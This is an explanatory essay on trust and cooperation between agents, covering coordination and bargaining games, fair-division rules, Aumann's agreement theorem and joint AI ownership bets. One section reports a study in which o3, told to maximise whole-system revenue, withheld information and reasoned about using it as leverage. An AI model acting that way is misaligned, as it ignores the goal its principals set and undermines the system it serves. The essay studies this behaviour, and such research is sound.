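An agent that cannot assume its partner values both sides' payoffs may decide to deal only with agents whose goals match its own. This caution rests on the familiar claim that agents can trust each other only if they count the same things as success. A partner with the same aims would seem to have no reason to betray anyone.

A common notion of success can mean two things. Two agents might score every outcome identically, so that whatever is good for one is equally good for the other. Or each might apply the same standard to itself, like two merchants who both want to be rich. If one merchant takes all the money, only he has succeeded, though both define success the same way. Identical scores make cooperation easier but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Agents that merely apply the same standard to themselves may be unable to cooperate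 at all.

### Agents with identical goals can still fail

Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot contact each other. Each scores 1 if they choose the same café and 0 if they don't. Their scores are always identical, but if both choose at random, they miss each other half the time. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this a *pure coordination problem*. It is easier than many other coordination problems because neither friend minds which café they choose. But even if they could contact each other, they could still fail if, for example, a message got lost.

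In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters care only about the average of their two payoffs. Each then scores 9 if both hunt the stag, 7 if both hunt hares, and 4 if they split up. A hunter gains 5 by joining a partner who hunts the stag and loses 3 by hunting it alone, so his break-even belief is 3/8, compared with 7/8 for a selfish hunter. If he thinks there is only a 30% chance that his partner will hunt the stag, he should hunt hares, even though he knows they want the same thing.

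Sharing a goal doesn't make someone competent either. A loyal but incompetent employee can want the shop to prosper as much as the shopkeeper does and still lose her money.

Telling agents to pursue a common goal is less reliable than giving them one, because they may not act on the instruction. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with teams of ten copies of the same language model. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request pieces, send copies of their own, and submit finished tasks. Sending was free, and a public directory showed who held what. The researchers told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

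A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything others asked for completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of this and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, but OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private reasoning notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 never did.

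The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as uncooperative. In the ordinary game, it answered 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. Its output fell to 17% only when the system made the requests, so it may have been reacting to the automated requests rather than refusing to help.

Paying agents for each piece they shared, at a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. This suggests that o3 was pursuing its own revenue, or at least treating the exchange as a negotiation, despite the instruction. All eight models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how often newer models behave this way. But they show that a developer cannot assume agents have a common goal just because their instructions contain one.

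### Agents with different goals can cooperate

Trade often depends on people wanting different things. Bill and Rose can both gain by swapping caps because he prefers red and she prefers blue. If both preferred red, no swap could please them both.

Repeated partners don't need to share goals or care about each other's goals either. The threshold for steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), depends only on an agent's own payoffs. A shopkeeper might count her success in money, while her seller counts his in days spent travelling. If her payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and his are 500, 300, 100 and 0, both have a threshold of 0.5 even though they have no common unit.

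Agents do need to agree that mutual cooperation is better for each of them than what they would get without cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, however, agents agree on this and still defect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) attributes defection to either greed or fear. Greed is a motive because defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation (T > R), and fear is a motive because mutual defection gives a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector (P > S). Confidence in the partner removes only the fear. For agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, concern for the partner or the prospect of future dealings has to outweigh the greed.

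### When success means beating the other

If each hunter judges his success only by how far he finishes ahead of the other, his payoff is his own catch minus his partner's.

| Game and goal | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, each wants a large catch | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, each wants to beat the other | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, each wants to beat the other | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

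The stag hunt has become a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. If his partner hunts the stag, a hunter gets 8 by hunting hares and 0 by hunting the stag too. If his partner hunts hares, he gets 0 by hunting hares and −8 by hunting the stag. He should therefore defect whatever he believes about his partner. The hunters have the same idea of success, and that shared idea prevents them from cooperating.

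Repeating the game doesn't help the rivals, however patient they are. Each can guarantee himself 0 by always defecting, and their payoffs always add up to 0, so no arrangement can give both of them more than 0. The folk theorem therefore gives no equilibrium that is better for both than mutual defection. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good for them, and neither loses anything when the relationship breaks down.

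Milder rivalry leaves some room for cooperation. If each hunter subtracts half of his partner's catch from his own, T is 8, R is 4.5 and P is 3.5. The stag hunt is now a prisoner's dilemma, but steady cooperation with a partner who plays grim trigger still pays if δ is at least 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. If each subtracts nine tenths, δ must be at least 0.97, which means the game lasts about 37 rounds on average.

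Rivalry also discourages cooperation less when there are more rivals. A hunter who wants to beat the average of 100 rivals subtracts only one hundredth of each rival's catch from his own. He still gains by sharing the stag with one of them, since both then move ahead of the other 99. His break-even belief is 88.5%, barely higher than the 87.5% of a hunter who ignores everyone else's catch. Two firms that compete for the largest market share can therefore have good reason to cooperate against the rest of the industry.

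Yadav and colleagues suspected that some of their language models became competitive when they could compare themselves with others, so they ran a version of the game in which agents could not see each other's revenues. Output rose by 29% for o3-mini and 49% for GPT-5-mini, but fell by 15% for Sonnet 4, which may have used the revenue information to coordinate. That version also removed public messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning, so rivalry is only one possible explanation.

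### Measuring common interest

Most games lie somewhere between identical goals and pure rivalry. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any game between two agents into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In each outcome, the shared part is the average of the two payoffs, which both agents receive. The opposed part is half the difference between their payoffs, which one agent gains and the other loses. Adding the two parts gives the original payoffs. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, the split is:

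| Outcome | Payoffs (first agent, second agent) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2.5 in the opposed part and loses 0.5 in the shared part, for a net gain of 2. If it defects against a defector, it gains 2.5 and loses 1.5, for a net gain of 1. Both agents would cooperate if only the shared part counted, but in this game the gain in the opposed part is always larger than the loss in the shared part. In the stag hunt, an agent that leaves a cooperator gains 4 in the opposed part but loses 5 in the shared part, so it does better to cooperate when its partner does.

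Kalai and Kalai use the split to find a fair division for agents who can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each agent receives the highest payoff available in the shared part, plus what it would get if both played the opposed part as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 3 + 0, or 3 each. In an example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), the best outcome gives one agent 600 and the other 80. The highest shared payoff is 340. The first agent's stronger position in the opposed part adds 100 to its payoff and takes 100 from the other's, so the fair division is 440 and 240. The first agent therefore pays the second 160.

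The split also gives a rough score of common interest, which is the percentage of the variance in payoffs across the four outcomes that comes from the shared part. The score is 100% for agents with identical goals and 0% for pure rivals. It is 15% in the prisoner's dilemma and 36% in the stag hunt, which fits the idea that the hunters have more in common than the prisoners do.

But the score is higher in the snowdrift game (46%) than in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, both agents agree that mutual cooperation is the best outcome and neither has a reason to leave it, whereas in the snowdrift game each would rather let the other do the work. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over all outcomes, including those the agents would never choose.

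The measure of conflict also depends on a common scale. If the second agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are doubled, mutual cooperation gives 3 and 6, and the measured conflict in that outcome rises from 0 to 1.5, although neither agent has any new reason to act differently. Assuming that agents can pay each other in something like money, which both value in the same way, avoids this problem, but the shopkeeper who counts money and the seller who counts travelling days have no such scale.

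The split also fails to separate an agent's own incentives from the effects of its choice on its partner. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates them by dividing a game into a part in which the agents' incentives agree, a part in which they conflict, and a "nonstrategic" part, the payoffs that an agent cannot change by its own choice. The nonstrategic part doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it greatly affects how good those equilibria are.

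In their sense, the prisoner's dilemma contains no conflicting incentives. One common score can describe both agents' incentives: 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. The first agent to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1, as in the original game. The harm each does to the other lies entirely in the nonstrategic part. Subtracting 3 from an agent's payoff whenever its partner cooperates changes only that part, and gives T = 2, R = 0, P = 1 and S = 0. Each agent still gains 2 or 1 by defecting, but both now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the dilemma disappears.

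The two methods answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Kalai and Kalai's split helps to find what two agents could achieve under a binding agreement. The split by Candogan and colleagues is more useful for predicting what the agents will do without such an agreement.

### Trust when interests conflict

In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) found that trust was more strongly related to cooperation when interests conflicted more. If trust depended on common goals, the relationship should have been weaker. They pooled 212 results from experiments in which everyone did better if all cooperated, but each person earned more by defecting. Most experiments measured trust by asking participants what they expected their partners to do, and the others used questionnaires about trust in people generally.

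To measure conflict in prisoner's dilemmas, Balliet and Van Lange used an index from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport:

index of cooperation = (R − P)/(T − S)

The top of the fraction is what both agents gain by cooperating, and the bottom is the gap between their payoffs when only one defects. The index is therefore high when the shared part of the game is large compared with the opposed part. For the standard prisoner's dilemma, it is 2/5.

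| Measure of trust and setting | Correlation with cooperation |
|---|---|
| Expectations about the partner, all studies | 0.58 |
| Trust in people generally, all studies | 0.26 |
| Expectations, index of 0.33 (more conflict) | 0.65 |
| Expectations, index of 0.50 (less conflict) | 0.45 |
| Expectations, individuals facing individuals | 0.60 |
| Expectations, groups facing groups | 0.43 |

Expectations accounted for about 42% of the variation in cooperation in the games with more conflict and 20% in those with less. The effect of conflict remained when Balliet and Van Lange controlled for differences between studies, such as payment, group size and the number of rounds (standardised coefficient −0.26, p = 0.014). They found no significant effect of conflict for general trust alone, but they had only 25 studies to test this.

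Their explanation is that when people are strongly tempted to defect, they cooperate only if they believe their partner has good motives. When the temptation is weak, they have other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to make a good impression.

These are correlations, so trust may not be the cause of cooperation. People who have already decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them. The correlation was about the same whether the experimenters asked about expectations before or after the choice, which doesn't settle the matter. A selfish agent has no use for trust in a single prisoner's dilemma, yet the correlation was 0.58 in both single and repeated games, so many participants were probably conditional cooperators who would not exploit a partner they trusted.

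The trend cannot continue all the way to pure rivalry. Two agents who only want to beat each other have an index of 0, because they are no better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The lowest index in the studies was 0.16. Trust seems to matter most when agents are strongly tempted to betray each other but would still lose something valuable by doing so.

### Disagreement over fair division

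Agents may agree that they should cooperate and still disagree about how to divide the gain. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and illustrate it with a game. Suppose two firms have to choose a technical standard, and their products work together only if they choose the same one. If both choose standard A, the first firm gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose standard B, each gets 2. If they choose different standards, both get 0.

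Both standards are equilibria, since a firm that switches alone gets nothing. Neither is better for both firms. To choose between them, the firms need a *welfare function*, a rule that ranks joint outcomes. Commonly used welfare functions give different answers, as the table shows for firms that can also toss a coin.

| Rule | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Standard A | 4, 1 |
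| Highest payoff for the worst-off firm | Standard B | 2, 2 |
| Highest product of the payoffs (Nash) | Toss a coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Equal fractions of each firm's best payoff (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Toss a coin | 3, 1.5 |

All four rules are impartial, so they ignore which firm is which. In a game with equilibria of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would choose the second, so an agent that insists on it is only serving its own interests. If the standards gave (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would recommend tossing a coin, for an average of 2.5 each. Serious disagreement arises when the game is lopsided and each side can defend its preferred outcome on principle.

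In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike here, everyone can tell what cooperation would be. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, offer a way to state the difference. They look for an outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could get from a partner who always makes its own best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, that benchmark is 1 for each agent, which mutual cooperation easily meets. For the two firms, the benchmarks are 4 and 2, and no outcome meets both.

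Payments would remove much of the disagreement. The firms could adopt standard A, and the first could pay the second 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. Kalai and Kalai's method recommends this division, and both firms prefer it to standard B. Rong and Halpern point out that agents cannot always reach such a division without side payments. Even with side payments, the firms would have to agree on the amount.

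### Learning agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem in 2021 with small programs that learned by trial and error, using two algorithms. In the first, a form of tit-for-tat, a program learned how two agents should behave to maximise a given welfare function, then played its part and punished its partner for departing from the plan. The second had no explicit welfare function, but each program took into account how its own behaviour would change what its partner learned.

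The programs played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the game of the two standards, and two games in which they moved around a grid to collect coins. In the first coin game, a player got 1 for any coin but lost 2 whenever the other player took a coin of its colour. The cooperative solution was for each player to take only coins of its own colour. In the second, both players had to reach some coins at the same time to collect them. They earned the highest total by always collecting these together, but one player benefited more. A rule that counted inequality as well as the total let the player who benefited less take some other coins for itself.

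Programs that had trained separately then played each other. They usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the first coin game. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than programs trained together when both followed the same rule, and generally much worse when they followed different rules. With the second algorithm, following different rules did little extra harm in the second coin game, because nearly all of its programs had learned similar, fairly equal ways of sharing.

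The tit-for-tat programs failed in two ways. In the game of the two standards, each kept choosing its own standard and did not respond to the disagreement. In the second coin game, a program sometimes treated its partner's attempt to follow another fair rule as defection, and punished it. A trustor can likewise mistake an honest difference of principle for betrayal.

Stastny and colleagues therefore developed *norm-adaptive* programs, which can follow more than one rule. Such a program starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner's behaviour fits another function on the list, the program picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no function on the list.

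In the game of the two standards, these programs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. Stastny and colleagues scored the second coin game on a scale where 0 meant complete failure and 1 the best possible result under one of the rules. A program that accepted only the rule of seeking the highest total scored 0.82 with a partner that had the same rule, but 0.12 with one that insisted on less inequality. With a partner that accepted either rule, it scored 0.69, so flexibility on one side recovered most of the loss.

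These programs knew each other's payoffs exactly and had the same correct model of the game. Agents often lack these advantages, and those with different beliefs about the world could disagree even if they had the same welfare function.

### Flexibility invites exploitation

A flexible agent avoids deadlock, but a stubborn partner can exploit it. If the first firm accepts either standard and the second insists on B, the first gets 2 instead of 4. The table gives the firms' long-run payoffs, assuming that two flexible firms are equally likely to settle on either standard.

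| | Second firm insists on B | Second firm accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First firm insists on A | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First firm accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a snowdrift game, so each firm does best to do the opposite of what the other does. If the first firm thinks the second will be flexible with probability p, insisting is worth 4p on average and being flexible is worth 2 + p. The first firm should therefore insist if it is confident enough that the second will give way, which here means p is above 2/3. The same threshold applies to the second firm.

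Stastny and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose each firm's strategy belongs to an equilibrium, but the two equilibria follow different rules. The first firm cannot get more than 2 from a partner committed to B, or it would have had a reason to abandon the equilibrium in which both get 2. Likewise, the second firm cannot get more than 1 from a partner committed to A. An agent can do better against partners with other rules only with a strategy that some partner could exploit.

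How flexible an agent should be thus depends on whom it expects to meet. If its partners have many different but reasonable rules, deadlock is the greater danger. An agent that often meets partners who only pretend to have principles should be more stubborn, or at least refuse outcomes that no impartial rule would support.

### Language models that bargain

Language models have negotiating habits that nobody specified as a welfare function. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from explicit probabilities, pushed for the largest gains and often rejected offers. People made concessions because they wanted to be fair, while the language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received. Total gains could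 look similar even when the behaviour was very different. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom reach deadlock, but a hard bargainer can probably exploit it easily.

Instructions can change how fairly a language model bargains. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that models pick up fairness in bargaining from their initial training on text, without any explicit guarantee. It also cites a study by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi in which models violated fairness more often when given aggressive instructions to maximise reward. Third-party enforcement reduced these violations but did not eliminate them. Two copies of one model may therefore bargain by different rules if one user asks for a fair deal and the other asks for the best price.

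In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, negotiate how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight hospital patients. One model received texts on one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients in greater need. In each of the 600 debates, the models argued for three rounds, and then each submitted a final division.

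The Rawlsian framework judges a division by how it treats the worst-off patient. When an agent with this framework faced a partner with no framework, its final division met 67% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, and its partner's met 37%. Against a biased partner, its division met only 59%, and its partner's met 6%. The agents in both pairings were therefore still far apart on this measure after debating, although Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can lead to fairer results than either agent would reach alone.

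The agents also followed their frameworks only loosely. The agent with the Rawlsian framework did less for the worst-off patient than agents with an ethics of care (70%) or a prioritarian framework (74%), which gives extra weight to disadvantaged people. A partner trying to adapt would therefore have to infer an agent's rule from its proposals rather than rely on the rule the agent stated.

None of these experiments puts two language models with rival fairness rules in the position of the two firms, where both lose if they fail to agree. In the hospital debates, only one agent had an ethical framework, and neither lost anything by disagreeing. It is still unclear how often such models would deadlock, or which would concede.

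Language models can discuss which principle to use, as Stastny and colleagues suggested in 2021 that future agents might. Discussion might help two firms find a coin toss or a payment that both consider fair. But the limit that Stastny and colleagues proved holds even when agents can communicate. An agent that changes its rule when it hears a good argument may also change it when a partner invents an argument to get a better deal.

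## Shared beliefs and shared ways of reasoning

Two agents with the same goal and the same idea of a fair division can still disagree about what to do. People often blame this on different "world views", a phrase that covers three things: beliefs about what is true or likely, such as whether next month will be wet; values, or which outcomes an agent considers better; and ways of reasoning from beliefs and values to a decision. Agents can share any one of these without the other two, and each affects trust differently.

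### One goal, two forecasts

Suppose the shopkeeper and the seller now own the shop together, and each wants it to earn as much as possible. They must stock either umbrellas or sun hats for the coming month. The right stock for the weather earns 100 and the wrong stock earns nothing. She thinks the chance of a wet month is 80%, while he thinks it is 30%.

If she chooses the stock, she will buy umbrellas and expect to earn 80. If he chooses, he will buy hats, and she expects only 20. She would therefore give up as much as 60 of the shop's income to keep the decision, even though she doesn't doubt his honesty, effort or goals. He expects 70 from hats and 30 from umbrellas, so he would give up as much as 40 to take the decision from her. If her forecast were 55%, his choice would lower her expected income by only 10, and she might let him decide to save herself the trouble.

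The economist Eric Van den Steen studies disagreements of this kind within organisations. In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (2010), he argues that people value control because they think their own decisions are better, and that they value it more when they disagree more. He concludes that one person should have full control of a project and receive all its income.

In the shop, for example, suppose the owners split the income equally and she chooses to stock umbrellas. He expects umbrellas to earn only 30, so his half is worth 15 to him. She expects them to earn 80, so his half is worth 40 to her. If she buys it for 35, he gets as much as he would have expected from choosing the stock himself and keeping half the income. She expects to have 45 left after paying him, compared with 40 without the sale.

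The drawback is that a seller with no share of the income has little reason to work hard. Even with a share, he may not work hard on a plan that he expects to fail. Van den Steen, in *The Limits of Authority*, argues that delegation can therefore motivate people, because they believe in their own decisions. Suppose the seller gets half of the income, and the right stock earns 100 if he works hard but only 60 if he doesn't. Working hard is as bad for him as losing 10. With hats, he expects hard work to bring him another 14 (a 70% chance of 20), so he works hard. With umbrellas, he expects only another 6, so he doesn't.

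If the shopkeeper is 80% sure of a wet month, she should still insist on umbrellas, because she expects them to earn 48 even if the seller doesn't work hard, while hats would earn 20 if he does. If she is only 55% sure, umbrellas would earn 33 and hats 45, so she should let him sell hats. But delegation makes coordination harder. If several sellers each follow their own forecast, their choices may not fit together, and someone may need the authority to overrule them.

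She could also try to change his mind. If she could raise the seller's forecast from 30% to just over 50%, he would work hard at selling umbrellas, and she would expect the shop to earn 80 instead of 48. But persuasion may not be possible. Van den Steen compares persuasion with authority in a similar setting, where a principal and an agent openly disagree about which decisions will succeed. They disagree only because they started from different probabilities, so neither has private information to offer the other.

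### When talking should end a disagreement

The owners might have reached their forecasts in another way. Suppose both began by thinking that a wet month was 50% likely. She then looked at a barometer that is right 80% of the time, and it pointed to wet weather. He looked in an almanac that is right 70% of the time, and it forecast dry weather. She would then put the chance of a wet month at 80% and he would put it at 30%, the same forecasts as before.

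Talking should resolve this disagreement. If each owner knows how reliable the other's source is, each can work out from the other's forecast what the other saw. The barometer makes the odds of a wet month 4 to 1, and the almanac multiplies them by 3/7. If the two sources make errors independently, the combined odds are 12 to 7, so both owners should now put the chance at 63%. They will then agree on umbrellas, so it will no longer matter who decides.

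The economist Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1976, known as the *agreement theorem*. It has three premises:

- The agents have a common prior, which means that they started from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen.
- They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.
- Their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge. Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

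If all three hold, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

The proof starts with M, everything that is common knowledge between the agents. M covers various cases that the first agent could tell apart by her own evidence. Her probability for the event must be the same number, q, in all of these cases, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is q. Its average over the cases is therefore also q, so her probability for the event given M alone is q. By the same argument, the second agent's probability equals his probability for the event given M alone. Agents with a common prior have the same probability for the event given M, so the two agents' probabilities are equal.

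Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and wins a prize if it is 1 or 4. The shopkeeper learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and the seller learns only whether it is card 4. If the card is 1, the shopkeeper puts the chance of a prize at 1/2 and the seller puts it at 1/3. The shopkeeper can work out the seller's number because the seller would say 1/3 for either card in the lower pair. The seller can work out the shopkeeper's number because the shopkeeper would say 1/2 for either pair.

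Their numbers are not common knowledge, because he thinks the card might be 3. If it were, she would have to allow for card 4, which would make him certain of a prize. Saying the numbers aloud removes the disagreement. Once he announces 1/3, both know the card is not 4. If it were 3, she would now announce 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so he learns that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

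Many people dispute the theorem's assumption of a common prior, though nobody disputes the theorem itself. Defenders of the assumption hold that rational people with the same information should believe the same things, so their beliefs can differ only if their information does. Critics reply that Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should revise its probabilities but not which probabilities it should start with. They also find it hard to say what a real person's prior would be, since nobody has held beliefs before having any evidence. Business partners who have shared everything they know also often continue to disagree. A defender could attribute this to poor reasoning or to doubts about each other's honesty, but then the theorem would still not describe those partners.

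When people start with different priors, shared evidence may not settle their dispute in time. Suppose the owners start from 80% and 30%, and both then see the 80% reliable barometer point to dry weather. She moves to 50% and he moves to about 10%, so they are still 40 points apart. Many more readings would bring them close together, but they have to order the stock this month.

A trustor should therefore find out why her partner disagrees before she decides how much to delegate. If he has seen something she hasn't, she has reason to listen to him and perhaps let him decide. If he only started from a different prior, his confidence gives her no reason to change her mind. She also has to consider whether he is reporting his forecast honestly, which is much easier to assume when both want the same thing.

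### How disagreement can create gains

Different beliefs can also help agents reach a deal. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

An equal split gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to the equal split, although they would rather share a cake than toss a coin for it.

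The bet conflicts with a well-known method for serving several people at once. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when the people share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights.

Suppose the robot follows this recipe with a weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Once it sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets all of it, and if r is below 1/3, Bob does. The colour has no effect, because neither person's enjoyment depends on it. When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But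 Critch and Russell show that one person would still expect no more than 20.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot then observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. If the cake is green, Bob gets it by the same calculation. The robot must also use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that person.

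The same rule also determines when the robot should not bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the better forecaster's weight would rise to 0.6. Giving that person the whole cake would score 18, so the robot would split it. This is the right result, because each of them would expect 18 from the bet and 20 from the split.

Over a series of observations, the weights can become very unequal. If Alice gives a probability of 90% to each of three events that Bob thinks are only 10% likely, and all three happen, her weight becomes 729 times his. Bob accepted this arrangement because he expected to gain from it, and once he has lost, he has a reason to back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. People who cannot enforce a bet therefore need to trust each other before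 they make one.

Whether the bet creates a real gain is also debatable. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting it gives a total of 40. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15 from the bet. The extra value they expect comes from two beliefs that cannot both be accurate. The bet is still clearly worth taking for Alice, given her own beliefs. But someone designing the robot for both of them has a reason to hesitate, because the arrangement they both prefer is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

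The result depends on Alice and Bob knowing that they disagree. If Alice thinks Bob may have seen the cake, his eagerness to bet on green is evidence that the cake is green. Once her probability for red falls below 2/3, she should prefer the equal split. Critch and Russell therefore assume that each person's beliefs are common knowledge, and that neither wants to revise their own further after learning what the other thinks. By Aumann's theorem, people with a common prior cannot have different beliefs that are common knowledge. The gain from betting therefore requires different priors, which defenders of the common prior reject.

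The shop's owners could use a bet of this kind if neither can afford to buy the other out. Suppose they stock half umbrellas and half hats, which earns 50 in any weather, and agree that she will take all the income if the month is wet and he will take it if the month is dry. She expects 40 and he expects 35, which is as much as each would expect from choosing all the stock alone and splitting the income equally.

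Critch and Russell think that many contracts between people with different beliefs contain hidden bets like this, and that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed. They also hope it would make joint ownership of a powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build separate ones.

### Evidence on shared values

A bet can't settle a difference in values, because no observation will show who was right. Many researchers have instead asked whether people place more trust in those whose values seem similar to their own. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They proposed that shared values lead people to trust the institutions and people responsible for a technology, and that this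 trust makes the technology seem more beneficial and less risky. Their model fitted the students' answers very well.

A good fit to the survey data does not show whether trust or the belief in shared values came first. A student who likes nuclear power may trust the industry for that reason and then assume that it shares her values. Her survey answers would look much the same as those of a student who trusts the industry because she thinks it shares her values.

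Vignette studies offer somewhat better evidence, because researchers control the descriptions people respond to. Schafheitle, Weibel and colleagues used one to study trust in the European Commission. They found that people's willingness to make a risky investment depended on both how well their values agreed with the Commission's and how well they thought the Commission performed. People seem to care about both motives and competence, as most accounts of trust predict.

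In a paid experiment by Koch, Dorrough and colleagues, 583 members of 30 groups in US society, such as Muslims, Democrats and the upper class, each played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of every group. Players knew only one group their partner belonged to. They expected more cooperation from groups whose conservative or progressive beliefs seemed close to their own, and they cooperated more with those groups. Each person faced all 30 groups, so a general tendency to trust people cannot explain why they cooperated more with some than with others. But similarity in socioeconomic success also increased cooperation, independently of beliefs, so some of the effect of shared beliefs may come from a broader preference for people like oneself.

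The link between shared values and trust differs between countries. Beilmann and Lilleoja (2015), in *Social trust and value similarity*, compared people's values with those that prevailed in their country, using data on 51,308 people in 29 European countries. People with typical values tended to trust others more in the Scandinavian countries, where trust is high, and less in countries where trust is low. One possible explanation is that wariness of strangers is part of the prevailing outlook in low-trust countries, so people who share that outlook are wary too.

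"Similar values" is also vague. Palomo-Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we on the same page?* that researchers do not know how people judge whether an institution's values resemble their own, or which values count most in that judgement. This matters because some shared values, such as the two merchants' desire to be rich, give no reason for trust.

### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

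Similarity might justify cooperation in another way, by making a partner's choice depend on the same reasoning as one's own. The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed a rule based on this idea. Let s be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An agent that cooperates then gets R with probability s and S otherwise. If it defects, it gets P with probability s and T otherwise:

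cooperating: sR + (1 − s)S

defecting: sP + (1 − s)T

Cooperating is better when s(R − P) > (1 − s)(T − S), which means:

s > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P))

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or 5/7. An agent that is 80% sure its partner will choose as it does expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. The threshold equals 1/(1 + index), where the index is Rapoport's index of cooperation, (R − P)/(T − S). The higher the index, the less similar the agents need to be.

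In Fischer's experiments, students cooperated more often in games with lower thresholds and when they thought their partner reasoned as they did. But they rated this similarity after choosing, so some who cooperated may have rated their partner as similar to justify their choice.

The rule assumes that a partner that does not match the agent does the opposite. If such a partner always defects instead, the agent gets 3s on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. The better choice at a given level of similarity can therefore depend on what the agent assumes about a partner that reasons differently.

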